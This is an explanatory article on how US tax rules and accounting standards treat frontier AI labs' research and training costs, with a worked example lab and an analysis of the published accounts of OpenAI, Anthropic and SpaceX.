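Companies with undeducted domestic costs from 2022–24 could deduct them all in 2025 or half in each of 2025 and 2026. A lab that spent $910 million in 2024 had $819 million left to deduct.

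### Which costs count as research

The main guidance on what counts as software development is the IRS's *Notice 2023-63* (2023). The IRS wrote it for the rule that preceded Section 174A, but the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in *Priorities for tech CFOs and tax leaders*, still uses the notice's definition for Section 174A.

The notice lists rent for equipment used in research as a research cost, which fits the lab's $700 million of rented compute. The notice also lists researchers' pay, including pay in shares. Testing counts as research until the software goes into service, so the $50 million of safety testing probably qualifies. If the IRS treated the testing as routine quality control, the lab could normally deduct it immediately as an ordinary business cost.

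Whether weights are software is less clear. The IRS defines software as code that makes a computer perform a function, and excludes most databases. A file of weights resembles both software and a database. This classification matters little for a frontier model, because work that resolves uncertainty about how to build a product counts as research anyway.

The data licence is outside the $910 million because buying another company's product is not research. The lab would probably deduct the licence over its three-year term, at $30 million a year, as it does in its published accounts. However, the IRS also counts amortisation of property used in research as a research cost. Under the old rule, the lab would have had to spread each $30 million charge over a further five years and could have deducted only $3 million in Year 1.

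Where the research is done now matters more than any of these distinctions. Contractors' work is classified by where they do it, regardless of where the client is. If a US lab pays people in Kenya $20 million to label data for a research project, it can probably deduct less than $1 million of that in the first year. This rule is harder to apply to a training run that researchers in San Francisco start on chips in Norway.

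### Deductions without profits

The example lab has no revenue in Year 1, so even a $910 million deduction saves it no tax that year. The deduction adds to a tax loss, which the lab can carry forward indefinitely. In any later year, though, past losses can offset at most 80% of the lab's taxable income.

With the licence deducted at $30 million a year, the lab's tax loss in Year 1 is $940 million under the current rule. It uses $456 million of that loss in each of Years 2 and 3, saving about $96 million of tax each year. At 10% interest, those savings are worth about $166 million in Year 1. A profitable company with the same costs would save $197 million immediately. Large technology companies therefore gain more from immediate deduction than start-ups do.

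Immediate deduction still matters to a lab that expects to become profitable. The example lab makes a profit of $200 million over three years. It pays about $48 million of tax under the current rule and would have paid about $138 million under the old one. If it did all the research abroad, it would pay about $201 million, more than its entire profit. The remaining deductions would reduce its tax in later years only if it still had income then.

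Under the old rule, a lab could owe tax in a year when it lost money. Suppose an older model had earned the example lab $300 million in Year 1, after the cost of serving customers. The lab would have reported a $640 million loss, but it would have had $179 million of taxable income and owed about $38 million in tax.

### Deferred tax

When a company has charged a cost against reported profit but not yet deducted it for tax, it can expect a lower tax bill later, and it records the expected saving as a deferred tax asset. Unused tax losses also create deferred tax assets. At the end of Year 1, the example lab has a deferred tax asset of $197 million under either rule, which is 21% of its $940 million loss. Under the old rule, $172 million of it comes from research costs not yet deducted and $25 million from tax losses. Under the current rule, all of it comes from tax losses.

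The tax saving depends on future profits. US GAAP requires a company to reduce its deferred tax asset by a valuation allowance if the company will more likely than not fail to use some of the asset. The lab's Year 1 loss after tax is $743 million without an allowance and $940 million with a full allowance.

A full valuation allowance at a young lab is weak evidence of what its managers expect, because accountants give recent losses more weight than forecasts. Removing the allowance is stronger evidence, since the managers have to convince their auditor that profits are likely. The removal also raises that year's profit without bringing in any cash, so investors should exclude this gain when judging how well the models are selling.

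Companies disclose where their deferred tax assets come from. An outsider can divide the part that comes from research by 21% to estimate how much research spending the company has yet to deduct.

### Whether the 2022 rule reduced research

Cowx, Lester and Nessa used these disclosures to measure the effect of the old rule. They found 570 listed companies that reported deferred tax assets because of it, totaling $59 billion.

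Cowx and colleagues tested whether research fell by comparing companies that had to follow the rule in their 2022 accounts with companies that did not yet have to. The rule applied to tax years beginning after 2021, so in 2022 it covered companies whose year ended in December but not those whose year ended in September, October or November. The comparison ran from 2019 to 2022 and included 1,011 companies, weighted so that the two groups had similar size, growth, cash and other characteristics.

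The affected companies' cash tax payments rose from about 20% of pre-tax profit to about 30%. Their research spending fell by 0.6% of assets relative to the comparison group, or about 4.5% of its usual level. Among the third of companies that did the most research for their size, research spending fell by 11.6%. Companies that were short of cash cut research, while those with plenty mostly cut share buybacks and investment in equipment instead.

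There is reasonably good evidence that the rule reduced research, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Only 93 of the 1,011 companies were in the comparison group. Limiting the affected companies to those that had disclosed the rule's impact gave an estimated fall of the same size, but it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.110). The study also covers only the first year, when many companies still hoped for repeal.

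I would put less weight on the headline figure, a cut of $18.0 billion among the most research-intensive companies. It is an average percentage fall multiplied by the companies' average size, which overstates the total if larger companies cut by a smaller percentage.

In the study's own example, the delay reduced the present value of the tax benefit from one year's research by 17%, from $63.8 million to $53.0 million. That is less than the fall of half reported in *Bad breaks*, SIEPR's policy brief on the same study. The sudden demand for cash probably explains more of the cuts than the lost value does.

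### Servers and bought models

Companies can deduct the full cost of servers in the first year, and this rule is permanent for equipment acquired and put into use after 19 January 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). If the example lab buys its $1,400 million of servers, it deducts the full amount in Year 1, although its published accounts may spread the cost over six years. Its tax loss is then $1,640 million and its reported loss is $473 million. Because the lab takes these deductions early, it will pay more tax later, so it records a deferred tax liability of about $245 million for the servers.

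Between 2022 and 2024 the research rule could cancel most of this benefit, because depreciation of research equipment is itself a research cost. A lab that bought $1.4 billion of servers in 2022 purely for domestic research could claim full first-year depreciation but had to spread it over five years, so it deducted only $140 million in the first year.

The tax code treats purchased models less generously than models a company develops itself. A company that buys a business's assets deducts the price of goodwill and most other intangibles evenly over fifteen years, under the U.S. Code section *Amortization of goodwill and certain other intangibles* (2023). In the earlier example, a buyer paid $3,000 million for the lab. If it bought the assets, it would deduct $200 million a year for fifteen years, even if it retired the model after two. If it bought the lab's shares, it would normally get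 no new deductions, though it would take over the lab's unused tax losses, subject to limits.

### The research credit and rented chips

The research credit reduces the tax bill itself. Under one common method, it is 14% of qualifying spending above half the average of the previous three years. If a company had no qualifying spending in at least one of those years, the credit is 6% of the current year's spending. The example lab is new, so its $860 million of compute and researchers' pay could earn a credit of about $52 million. If the compute did not qualify, the credit would be less than $10 million. The lab has to either reduce its research deduction by the amount of the credit or accept a smaller credit, and it has to carry the credit forward until it owes tax.

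Payments for rented computers qualify for the R&D credit if someone else owns and operates the machines, they are off the company's premises, and the company is not their "primary user". The last condition is a problem for labs because they often reserve whole clusters. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to change the rule. The Treasury wrote the condition to stop companies renting their own computers back to themselves. Andrew Leahey, a law professor, supports OpenAI's request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), arguing that the test should instead depend on who bears the risks of ownership, such as the fall in the hardware's value.

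The condition could also deny a lab the research credit on a cost that the accounting rules may let it record as an asset. If a lab signs a $400 million contract for a cluster used only for the final run, it may be able to record that cost as part of its weights, but the same exclusive use could lose it $24 million of credit. Buying the chips would not help, because the credit does not cover depreciation.

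### The minimum tax on book profit

The corporate alternative minimum tax applies to companies with average profits above $1 billion. They must pay at least 15% of an adjusted version of the profit in their published accounts, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). The example lab is far too small for the tax to apply.

The leftover research deductions from 2022–24 exposed some large companies to this tax. The deductions reduced taxable income in 2025 and 2026 but not book profit, because the companies had expensed the research in their accounts years earlier. Suppose a company has a book profit of $2,000 million and $1,500 million of leftover deductions. Its ordinary tax would be 21% of $500 million, or $105 million, but the minimum tax would be $300 million.

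In February 2026 the IRS let companies subtract these leftover deductions from the profit used for the minimum tax (EY, 2026). In the example, the minimum falls to $75 million, so the company pays its ordinary tax of $105 million. Accounting Today's *IRS grants tech, pharma a tax break boost from Trump deduction* puts the accelerated tax savings from the backlog at $67 billion in 2026. The rules are still provisional. Officials planned to propose new regulations by the end of 2026, and in August the American Institute of CPAs asked for changes to three of the notices, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Seeks Clarity and Guidance for Three CAMT Notices* (2026).

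The minimum tax gives a very profitable lab a reason to keep expensing its weights on its books. If it instead recorded $490 million of training costs as an asset, its book profit that year would be $490 million higher, and its minimum tax could be up to $74 million higher unless the Treasury allowed an adjustment.

### The UK and China

Since April 2023, UK companies have been able to claim research relief on data licences and cloud computing. The main relief is a taxable credit worth 20% of qualifying costs. A loss-making company can receive it in cash, up to a cap based largely on its payroll taxes. A UK lab with the example lab's $910 million of costs could claim up to $182 million before tax.

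China allows companies to deduct up to 200% of qualifying research spending, according to Cowx, Lester and Nessa. On $910 million of qualifying spending, the deduction could reach $1,820 million. Zhipu and MiniMax are still making losses, so they can't benefit immediately as a profitable company could. Chinese tax losses normally expire after five years, or ten for qualifying technology companies.

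## Reading the published accounts of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are the US companies whose accounts best show how frontier labs apply these rules. Google and Meta also build large models, but they combine the cost with the costs of much bigger businesses in their accounts.

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited statements and reported them on his site, Where's Your Ed At. The *Financial Times* verified the documents. Anthropic's figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Auditors have checked its annual figures but not those for 2026.

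The Anthropic column below takes its totals from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and the two cost lines from Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Its "other operating expenses" are the remainder.

| $ billion | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 | 16.29 |
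| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 2.4 |
| Research and development | 19.18 | 9.7 |
| Other operating expenses | 7.30 | 4.9 |
| **Operating loss** | **20.92** | **0.69** |
| Loss from changes in fair value | 41.55 | 72.39 |
| **Net loss** | **60.35** | **80.75** |

Anthropic's business nearly broke even, but the bottom row alone makes it look worse off than OpenAI. It is better to read the notes on accounting policies first and the net loss last.

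### Accounting policies

The notes follow the main financial statements. In a prospectus they come after hundreds of pages about the business and its risks, so the quickest way to find them is through the index to the financial statements. One of the first notes usually summarises the significant accounting policies. The relevant paragraphs cover software development costs, research and development, property and equipment, and revenue.

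SpaceX expensed all its software development costs from 2023 to 2025, so the cost of training Grok models in those years reduced profit immediately. Its policy uses the technological feasibility test from the rules for software that customers receive, even though most people use Grok as a hosted service. Possible reasons are that SpaceX also sells equipment containing its software and that xAI has released the weights of some older Grok models.

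The main press reports on Anthropic's S-1 do not quote its policy on training costs, but the company's figures strongly suggest that it expenses them. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its capital spending in the first half of 2026 at $482 million. Companies normally report the cost of software they capitalise among their investments, so even if all $482 million were training costs, it would be less than 5% of what Anthropic spent on research. The inference would fail only if Anthropic reported capitalised software separately from its capital spending.

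The evidence for OpenAI is similar. The company expensed $10.59 billion of Microsoft's bills as research and development in 2025, and cash made up nearly half of its recorded assets at the end of the year.

### Research and development expense

OpenAI's research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, which was 56% of its operating costs, and 55% of that $19.18 billion went to Microsoft. Where's Your Ed At treats the Microsoft payments as the cost of training models, but "research compute" is a safer description because the payments would also cover experiments.

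OpenAI's income statement does not separate the cost of final training runs, which produce the released models, from other research costs. Denain and Wu's estimates allow a rough split. They estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At that share of the 2025 Microsoft research bill, final runs would have cost about $1.0 billion. At MiniMax's share of 22.6%, they would have cost about $2.4 billion. Either way, at least $8 billion went on experiments, generated data and models that OpenAI did not release. The total for final runs may be higher, because OpenAI also rented chips from other suppliers in 2025.

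Kahn describes the $9.7 billion in Anthropic's research line as computing and infrastructure costs, but the whole company's compute and infrastructure expense was only $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion is therefore probably the entire research line, including pay. If the $2.4 billion cost of revenue was all compute, about $6.5 billion of compute was left for research and other uses. This fits Downing's (2026) estimate, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, that less than a third of Anthropic's compute served customers. At the same shares as before, final runs would have cost Anthropic between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion in six months.

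Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's Epoch AI note *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. When a lab growing this quickly expenses its research, it charges the cost of a larger future model against the revenue of a smaller current one.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). If Anthropic recorded its weights as assets, a useful life of several years would be hard to defend.

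### Cost of revenue

OpenAI's gross margin was 43% in 2025, up from 28% in 2024. Anthropic's was about 85% in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue rose 135% from a year earlier. That puts its cost of revenue in the first half of 2025 at about $1.0 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, a gross margin of little more than 10%.

A rise that steep could mean that each request became cheaper to serve, that customers paid more for better models, or that Anthropic changed how it divides compute between customers and research. The filing does not show which explanation is correct. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that Anthropic does not report how many tokens (small pieces of text or other data) it processed for customers. Most of its usage-based sales are priced by the token, so investors cannot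 calculate revenue or cost per token without that figure. The SEC already requires oil and gas producers to report their production, average price and average cost, and Strauss and O'Reilly want a similar rule for AI developers, with a common definition of a token.

One figure in the amended filing shows the effect of price alone. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

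### Capital spending

Anthropic's capital spending was small compared with the cash its operations generated. In the first half of 2026, the company had $3.93 billion of cash from operations despite an operating loss, partly because some of its expenses, such as pay in shares, use no cash. After capital spending, it had about $3.45 billion left.

In 2025, SpaceX's AI segment had an operating loss of $6.36 billion but adjusted EBITDA of minus $1.24 billion. The $5.12 billion difference consists of costs that adjusted EBITDA leaves out, which are depreciation, amortisation and, usually, share-based pay and some one-off costs. Much of the difference comes from SpaceX's heavy spending on equipment. Depreciation of data centres is probably the largest item, though the segment also includes the social network X, which brought intangible assets that SpaceX has to amortise.

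The example lab's Year 1 EBITDA is $700 million higher if it buys its servers than if it rents its compute, even though it trains the same model on the same number of chips. If it rents, its loss is $940 million, and adding back the $30 million charge for data gives EBITDA of minus $910 million. If it buys the servers and depreciates them over six years, its loss is $473 million and its EBITDA is minus $210 million, but it has also paid $1,400 million for equipment.

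Anthropic is moving closer to SpaceX's approach. Until recently it mostly bought computing as a service and expensed the fees as capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. That is about $32 billion a year once all the equipment has arrived. Tully writes that Anthropic will also buy the chips for some data centres that other companies operate.

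If the Broadcom contracts are finance leases, part of their cost will be recorded as interest, which is deducted after operating profit. Anthropic's operating profit could then improve from one year to the next without its compute becoming any cheaper, so anyone comparing years would need to check how much capacity had moved from service contracts to leases.

### Purchase commitments

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something in the future. Like a lease that has not started, it usually appears in the notes but not as a liability, because the supplier has not yet delivered anything to pay for.

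In its amended filing, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, including contracts it signed after 30 September. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that almost all of it is for compute and infrastructure. Investors can't learn much from the total until it is broken down. The second, third and fourth rows below come from AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), which relays CNBC, Reuters and Renaissance Capital, and the fifth comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

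| Anthropic's commitments | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Total | 895.4 |
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | 69.8 |
| Expected before the end of 2030 | nearly half the total |
| Anthropic can still terminate, or conditions have yet to be met | about 213.8 |
| Further estimated compute payments, outside the total | 150–175 |

The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than the roughly $68 billion of revenue Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56–63 billion before fees. Anthropic therefore looks able to make the next year's payments even if its revenue stops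 growing, but its ability to make later payments depends on growth.

Customers have promised far less. Kahn puts Anthropic's remaining performance obligations, meaning contracted sales it has yet to deliver, at about $10.8 billion in June 2026. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

Published totals for these commitments differ widely, mostly because they have different dates and cover different contracts. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) uses a draft of the S-1, and its total includes up to $150 billion of deals still in negotiation. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October version, and Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. Between that version and the November amendment, the commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

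If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic's accounts would probably be slow to show the resulting losses. IFRS requires a company to record a loss as soon as the unavoidable cost of a contract exceeds the expected benefits. US GAAP has no such general rule for service contracts, so Anthropic would mostly report the losses as the bills arrived. Equipment it had already leased or bought would be subject to impairment tests.

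Committing to too little compute is also expensive. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, and in the third quarter of 2026 it had not reserved enough. Compute costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on capacity rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

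Only part of the $5.0 billion is an extra cost, because Anthropic would also have paid for the same chips under a long contract. If short-term prices were 50% higher than long-contract prices, the extra cost was about $1.7 billion. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter, so expensive compute reduced its profit but did not cause the loss by itself.

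### Related parties

A related party is someone who can influence a company's decisions, such as a large shareholder. Companies disclose their dealings with related parties because the prices may differ from those that strangers would agree on. A US prospectus has a separate section for dealings with directors and major shareholders, titled "Certain Relationships and Related Person Transactions" in SpaceX's prospectus.

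Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and its main supplier. Where's Your Ed At reports what OpenAI charged to each line for Microsoft's services in 2025:

| $ billion | Total expense | Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 6.05 | 81% |
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 9% |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | 3% |
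| **Total** | **33.98** | **17.21** | **51%** |

Half of OpenAI's operating costs therefore depended on prices agreed with a shareholder. OpenAI's losses understate what its models would cost an independent company if Microsoft charged less than the market rate, and overstate it if Microsoft charged more. Some of the $6.05 billion may also be revenue that OpenAI shares with Microsoft under their partnership rather than a payment for chips.

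OpenAI owed Microsoft about $3.6 billion at the end of 2025, equal to two and a half months of bills. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million during the year, and SoftBank, another large investor, paid $867 million. If all of these payments were revenue, the two investors accounted for about 9% of OpenAI's sales.

Anthropic's filing gives less detail on the equivalent relationships. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in the company, sell it computing power and resell its models. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic leaves out its payments to each partner and the revenue each one brings in. When they wrote, it had also not filed the compute contracts with its S-1, although SEC rules require a company to disclose contracts on which its business substantially depends.

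### Charges below operating profit

Operating profit or loss covers the business itself. Interest, taxes and gains or losses on financial instruments appear below it, and for both OpenAI and Anthropic these items are much larger than anything above it.

The main cause, as at MiniMax, is funding that the company records as a liability and revalues as its own value rises. Suppose the example lab raises $200 million by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that will convert into 10% of its shares, when the company is worth $2,000 million. If another investor later values the company at $3,000 million, the shares owed to the noteholders are worth $300 million. The lab may have to increase its recorded liability to that amount and report the $100 million increase as a loss, although it pays no cash.

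OpenAI recorded a loss of $41.55 billion in 2025 from changes in the fair value of convertible interests and of warrants, which are rights to obtain shares on agreed terms. Investors valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $500 billion a year later. The steps from its operating loss to the figure in the headlines are:

| OpenAI, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
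| Add: change in fair value of convertible interests and warrants | 41.55 |
| Subtract: interest income and other items | 2.12 |
| **Net loss** | **60.35** |
| Subtract: share of the loss belonging to other owners | 21.82 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **38.53** |

The last subtraction looks more like a normal step in group accounts than a removal of costs, which is how Where's Your Ed At describes it. When a parent company controls a subsidiary but does not own all of it, it reports all of the subsidiary's losses and then shows how much of them falls on the other owners. The costs are still in the $20.92 billion, which is the relevant figure for judging what OpenAI's models cost and earn, because neither the revaluation nor the division of losses among owners measures that.

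Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, of which Strauss and O'Reilly attribute $94.3 billion to convertible notes and similar contracts. Its operating loss was $1.3 billion, and it earned $2.4 billion of interest. Other items below the operating line must therefore account for about $10.8 billion of the loss, which is large enough to be worth looking for in the notes to the accounts.

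Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the first-half loss as the result of a rising share price and says the notes have in effect already converted. He is right that the loss reveals little about the business. The charge should disappear once the notes become shares, because a company does not count changes in the value of its own ordinary shares in its profit or loss. Anthropic's net result could then improve by tens of billions of dollars in a single year, even if its sales and spending stayed the same.

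### Comparing the three

SpaceX owns much of its AI hardware, while OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented theirs. Operating loss compares them more fairly than adjusted EBITDA because it includes depreciation, but it still makes a company that has just bought its servers look better than it should, as the example lab's figures show.

SpaceX's AI business, the segment that contains Grok, also has other sources of revenue. Kahn lists it among the four suppliers to which Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion in total, so part of Anthropic's research expense is SpaceX's revenue. Parekh reports that the AI business drove SpaceX's first profit as a public company in October 2026, but a profit from renting out chips would be weak evidence that Grok covers its costs.

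OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud partners differently. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic can report revenue of $100 and an expense of $20 (gross), or revenue of $80 (net). Profit is the same either way. Anthropic reports gross and puts the partners' share in sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI reportedly counts only its own share of what Microsoft earns from reselling its models.

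More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue, over $13 billion in the first nine months of 2026, came through the cloud partners. Anthropic does not disclose the share they keep. If it was 20%, reporting revenue net of that share would have cut Anthropic's total revenue by about $2.7 billion, or 8%. Recording the same 20% in cost of revenue instead of sales and marketing would have lowered its first-half gross margin from 85% to about 77%.

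Each company also has to decide how to divide its compute costs between serving customers and research. The same chips can be used for both in a single day, and some uses are hard to classify, such as answering free users whose conversations later help to train a model. If Anthropic had assigned another $1 billion of its first-half compute costs to serving customers, its gross margin would have fallen to 79% and its research expense to $8.7 billion, with no change in its operating loss. Outsiders have little to check the split against, since Anthropic does not report how much of its contracted capacity is in use.

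## Recalculating a lab's profit with its models as assets

No US lab publishes the cost of its final training runs, so outsiders cannot restate a lab's profit exactly. Every figure is available for the example lab, so its accounts can be restated to show what capitalising the weights would change.

### Two versions of the same three years

The capitalised version below uses the most favourable case under the US rules, in which $490 million of Year 1 costs become an asset that the lab amortises over two years. The lab rents its compute, and the figures are before tax.

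| $ million | Expensed: Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Capitalised: Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Compute to serve customers | 0 | −400 | −400 | 0 | −400 | −400 |
| Data licence | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Exploratory runs | −300 | 0 | 0 | −300 | 0 | 0 |
| Final training run | −400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Researchers' pay | −160 | 0 | 0 | −120 | 0 | 0 |
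| Safety testing | −50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amortisation of weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −245 | −245 |
| **Profit or loss** | **−940** | **570** | **570** | **−450** | **325** | **325** |
| Cash in or out | −1,000 | 600 | 600 | −1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Weights on the balance sheet at year end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 490 | 245 | 0 |

Both versions add up to a profit of $200 million, and the cash is the same every year.

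### A successor at three times the cost

Few labs build one model and stop. Suppose that in Year 2 the example lab also builds a successor, which reuses the licensed data and costs three times as much as the first model in every other respect:

| Year 2, $ million | Expensed | Capitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the first model | 570 | 325 |
| Successor's exploratory runs | −900 | −900 |
| Successor's final run | −1,200 | 0 |
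| Successor's researchers' pay | −480 | −360 |
| Successor's safety testing | −150 | 0 |
| **Profit or loss** | **−2,160** | **−935** |

The two results differ by $1,225 million because the lab adds $1,470 million to its assets and amortises only $245 million of the first model. The recorded cost of its weights therefore rises from $490 million to $1,715 million. In any year, the difference between the two results equals the increase in this recorded cost.

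Fast growth therefore widens the gap. If the successor had cost the same as the first model, the gap would have been $245 million in Year 2, and zero in Year 3 if a third model had also cost the same. If costs triple every year, the gap reaches $3,430 million in Year 3. With a two-year life and spending that multiplies by *g* each year, the gap eventually settles at 1 − ½(1/*g* + 1/*g*²) of the year's capitalised cost. That is zero for a lab with constant spending, 62.5% for one that doubles its spending each year and 78% for one that triples it.

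Real labs would gain less from capitalising their final training runs because these runs take a smaller share of their research budgets. Based on the shares estimated earlier, OpenAI's final runs probably cost between $1.0 billion and $2.4 billion in 2025. Capitalising their full cost would have cut its operating loss from $20.92 billion to no less than $18.5 billion.

### A rival's release

Now suppose the lab builds no successor, and a rival releases a better model at the end of Year 2. The lab's weights are on its books at $245 million, but it now expects them to bring in only $100 million after the cost of serving customers, and a buyer would pay $95 million for them. The weights fail the impairment test, so the lab writes them down by $150 million, to $95 million.

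| Profit or loss ($ million) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensed | −940 | 570 | 70 | −300 |
| Capitalised | −450 | 175 | −25 | −300 |

The capitalised accounts show part of the damage in Year 2, when the rival's model comes out, whereas the expensed accounts show Year 2 as the lab's best year yet, followed by a collapse in Year 3.

If the lab had also built the successor, it would have had $1,715 million of weights on its balance sheet when the rival's model appeared. A rival good enough to take customers from the old model might also take many of the customers the lab expected for the new one.

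### Each model as a company of its own

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that annual accounts make labs look worse than they are. He was speaking on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and used these round numbers:

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the model trained the year before | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
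| Cost of training the next model | −100 | −1,000 | −10,000 |
| **Company's result** | **−100** | **−800** | **−8,000** |

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* quotes the CEO as saying, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year." The 2023 model cost $100 million and earned $200 million, and the 2024 model cost $1 billion and earned $2 billion. Both would be profitable if each were a separate company, but the company's losses grow every year.

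Amodei saw two ways for this to end. Labs might become unable to make their models any larger, which would leave them with large and very profitable businesses. Or the models might stop improving, and a lab would then lose what it had spent on its last model and return to its earlier scale.

In accounting terms, he capitalises the cost of training each model and charges it against that model's revenue. If the example lab did this with all its research costs, including exploratory work, it would report a $115 million profit in Year 2, even while building the successor. US rules do not allow this, because they treat exploratory runs and the related pay as research. Under the most favourable treatment they allow, the lab would report a $935 million loss that year.

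### Which costs the argument counts

Amodei called his example "cartoonish" and left out the cost of running the model for customers. Revenue in the example is twice the training cost, so the model makes money only if its gross margin is above 50%. At OpenAI's 2025 margin of 43%, the $200 million of revenue would leave $86 million, less than the $100 million spent on training. At the 85% margin that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, it would leave $170 million.

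He repeated the argument in February 2026 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, this time including the cost of serving customers. A model costs $1 billion to train, earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion. The company loses $7 billion because it is spending $10 billion on the next model.

Neither version specifies what the training cost covers. If the first example's $100 million were only the final run, and final runs used about a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the full cost would be about $1 billion, and revenue of $200 million would cover only about a fifth of it.

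### How long a model sells

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tests the argument on OpenAI's GPT-5, the company's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI's revenue in those four months was about $6 billion, and running its models cost about $4 billion, a gross margin of around 30%. Staff, marketing and administration cost roughly the remaining $2 billion. These costs exclude the share of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft.

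They then compared the $2 billion of gross profit with the cost of development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research between releasing o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. Earning that back at the same rate of profit would have taken ten months, but GPT-5 had only four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

The calculation is rough. It counts revenue from every OpenAI product, since the company does not report revenue by model, and there is no clean way to decide which research belongs to GPT-5. Some of the $5 billion will also help later models. But the conclusion holds even at a gross margin of 45%, the top of their range, which would have given a gross profit of only $2.7 billion. The audited accounts put OpenAI's research expense for 2025 at $19.18 billion, well above the $15 billion they assumed, so the shortfall was probably larger than they thought.

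The same test gives a different answer for Anthropic. Its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was about $13.9 billion, more than the $12.65 billion in operating expenses it reported for all of 2025. Models released in 2026 may therefore have earned back their cost within months, at least at Anthropic, although the result depends on how the company divides compute between customers and research.

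Anthropic also reports a figure that avoids this problem, because it divides revenue by the cost of all compute. The fourth-quarter and second-quarter figures below are from Tully, and the other two follow from totals in the company's filings:

| Quarter | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $0.70 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 |
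| Third quarter of 2026 | about $1.70 |

In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit after expensing all its research, so the company as a whole was profitable as well as its models. Part of the reason was a shortage of compute. Amodei had told Patel that a lab that buys too little compute will be very profitable but have no compute left for research. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid high prices for extra capacity and went back to a loss.

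Model lifetimes still look short. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, though that is partly to be expected when revenue grows this fast. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers' dislike of several recent Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

### Whether successors are optional

The model-as-a-company argument treats the next model as a separate investment that a lab could decline to make. Patel objected that a frontier lab that stopped training would make a profit for about two months, then lose its margins because it would no longer have the best model. Amodei agreed that training the next model is a large part of the business, but argued that costs will level off because the economy cannot keep up with compute growing about threefold a year.

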